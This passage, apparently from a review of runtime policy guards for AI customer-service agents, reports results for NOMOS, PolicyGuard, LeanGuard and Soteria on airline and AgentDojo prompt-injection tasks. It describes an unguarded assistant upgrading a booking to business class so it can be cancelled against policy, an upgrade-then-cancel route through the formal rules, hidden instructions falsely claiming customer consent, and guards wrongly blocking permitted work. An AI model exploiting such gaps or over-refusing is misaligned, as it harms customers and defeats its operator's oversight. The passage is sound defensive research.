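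The handwritten rules also shared an error with the extracted ones. Both prohibited any change to a basic-economy reservation, although the policy allows a change of cabin that keeps the same flights. All 228 airline refusals in a replay looked correct when checked against the handwritten rules, but a closer review of some of them found at least four that wrongly blocked a cabin upgrade.

On AgentDojo, another test with hidden malicious instructions, the cost of false rejections varied widely:

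| Type of task | Successful attacks, before → after | Normal tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The main rule blocks changes involving a person, address or file that the user did not name. This stops a payment to an attacker's account, but it also stops an assistant from inviting a colleague whose address it correctly found in a document. The loss of legitimate actions is greatest in Slack tasks, which often depend on details the assistant has to look up.

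Running NOMOS costs almost nothing. Each decision takes about 3 microseconds, and the language model is needed only when the policy changes.

### Conditions that depend on the conversation

Some rules concern what the customer and the assistant have said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, divided the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. By their classification, 10 of the 29 need only lookup results, which formal rules can use. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the assistant offered insurance or the customer agreed to the booking.

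A check that examines only the proposed call cannot enforce such a rule. The assistant could propose the same booking whether the customer agreed or refused, so the check would return the same result in both cases, and one of those results would be wrong.

PolicyGuard has a second language model read the conversation, the policy and a checklist before each change. If something is missing, this model blocks the call and returns instructions for the next step. Kang and colleagues tested it on 50 airline tasks, counting a task as solved only if all four attempts succeeded. With PolicyGuard, the share solved rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models passed all 24 tasks in which the assistant should refuse a request. When GPT-5.4 instead reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it solved only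 50%.

In another version, the reviewing model had the policy but no checklist. It completed 26% of attempts at tasks that required a change, and 0% when the researchers removed the conversation from its input.

A model's judgment can still be too lenient or too strict. PolicyGuard accepted an assistant's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the airline's system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another case, it blocked a customer who had written, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply was not simply "yes".

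With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard increased the average time per task from 32 to 45 seconds and the total cost of 200 runs from $10.83 to $13.08. It makes sense to let ordinary code check balances and dates, and to use a model only for conditions that require interpreting the conversation. LeanGuard's design avoids some of that interpretation with a separate confirmation screen, where each approval covers one exact action and works only once.

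### What the guarantees assume

The formal rules must match the policy. In one airline task, an unguarded assistant upgraded a reservation to business class so that the customer could cancel it, a workaround that *Soteria* says the policy does not permit. But Soteria's rule on cancellations requires only an earlier lookup showing business class. An assistant could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that no flights had been flown and then cancel. This sequence would satisfy every formal rule about the cancellation, so it would be in E but not in T.

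The tool descriptions must also be accurate. Suppose the tool that calculates the hours since booking ignores time zones and returns 20 when the true figure is 27. If its postcondition requires only a nonnegative number, the result will pass both Soteria's proof and its monitor, and the assistant will cancel the booking too late. LeanGuard refuses calls to tools whose effects it cannot determine, such as general system commands. This is safer but makes those tools unavailable.

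Finally, the data must be current and come from a reliable source. Soteria's rule accepts any earlier check of whether flights have been flown, even if a flight has departed since. LeanGuard takes a new snapshot of the company's records before each decision, but it would still rely on a tampered record. Both LeanGuard and NOMOS ignore the assistant's claims, so a hidden instruction stating that the customer has agreed does not count as approval. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, however, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had recorded some approvals incorrectly.

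Even with correct rules and data, these systems control only the calls that pass through them. An assistant can still give a customer false or harmful information in its reply. In LeanGuard's tests on customer service and travel, attacks carried out through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the check and 41.0% without it.
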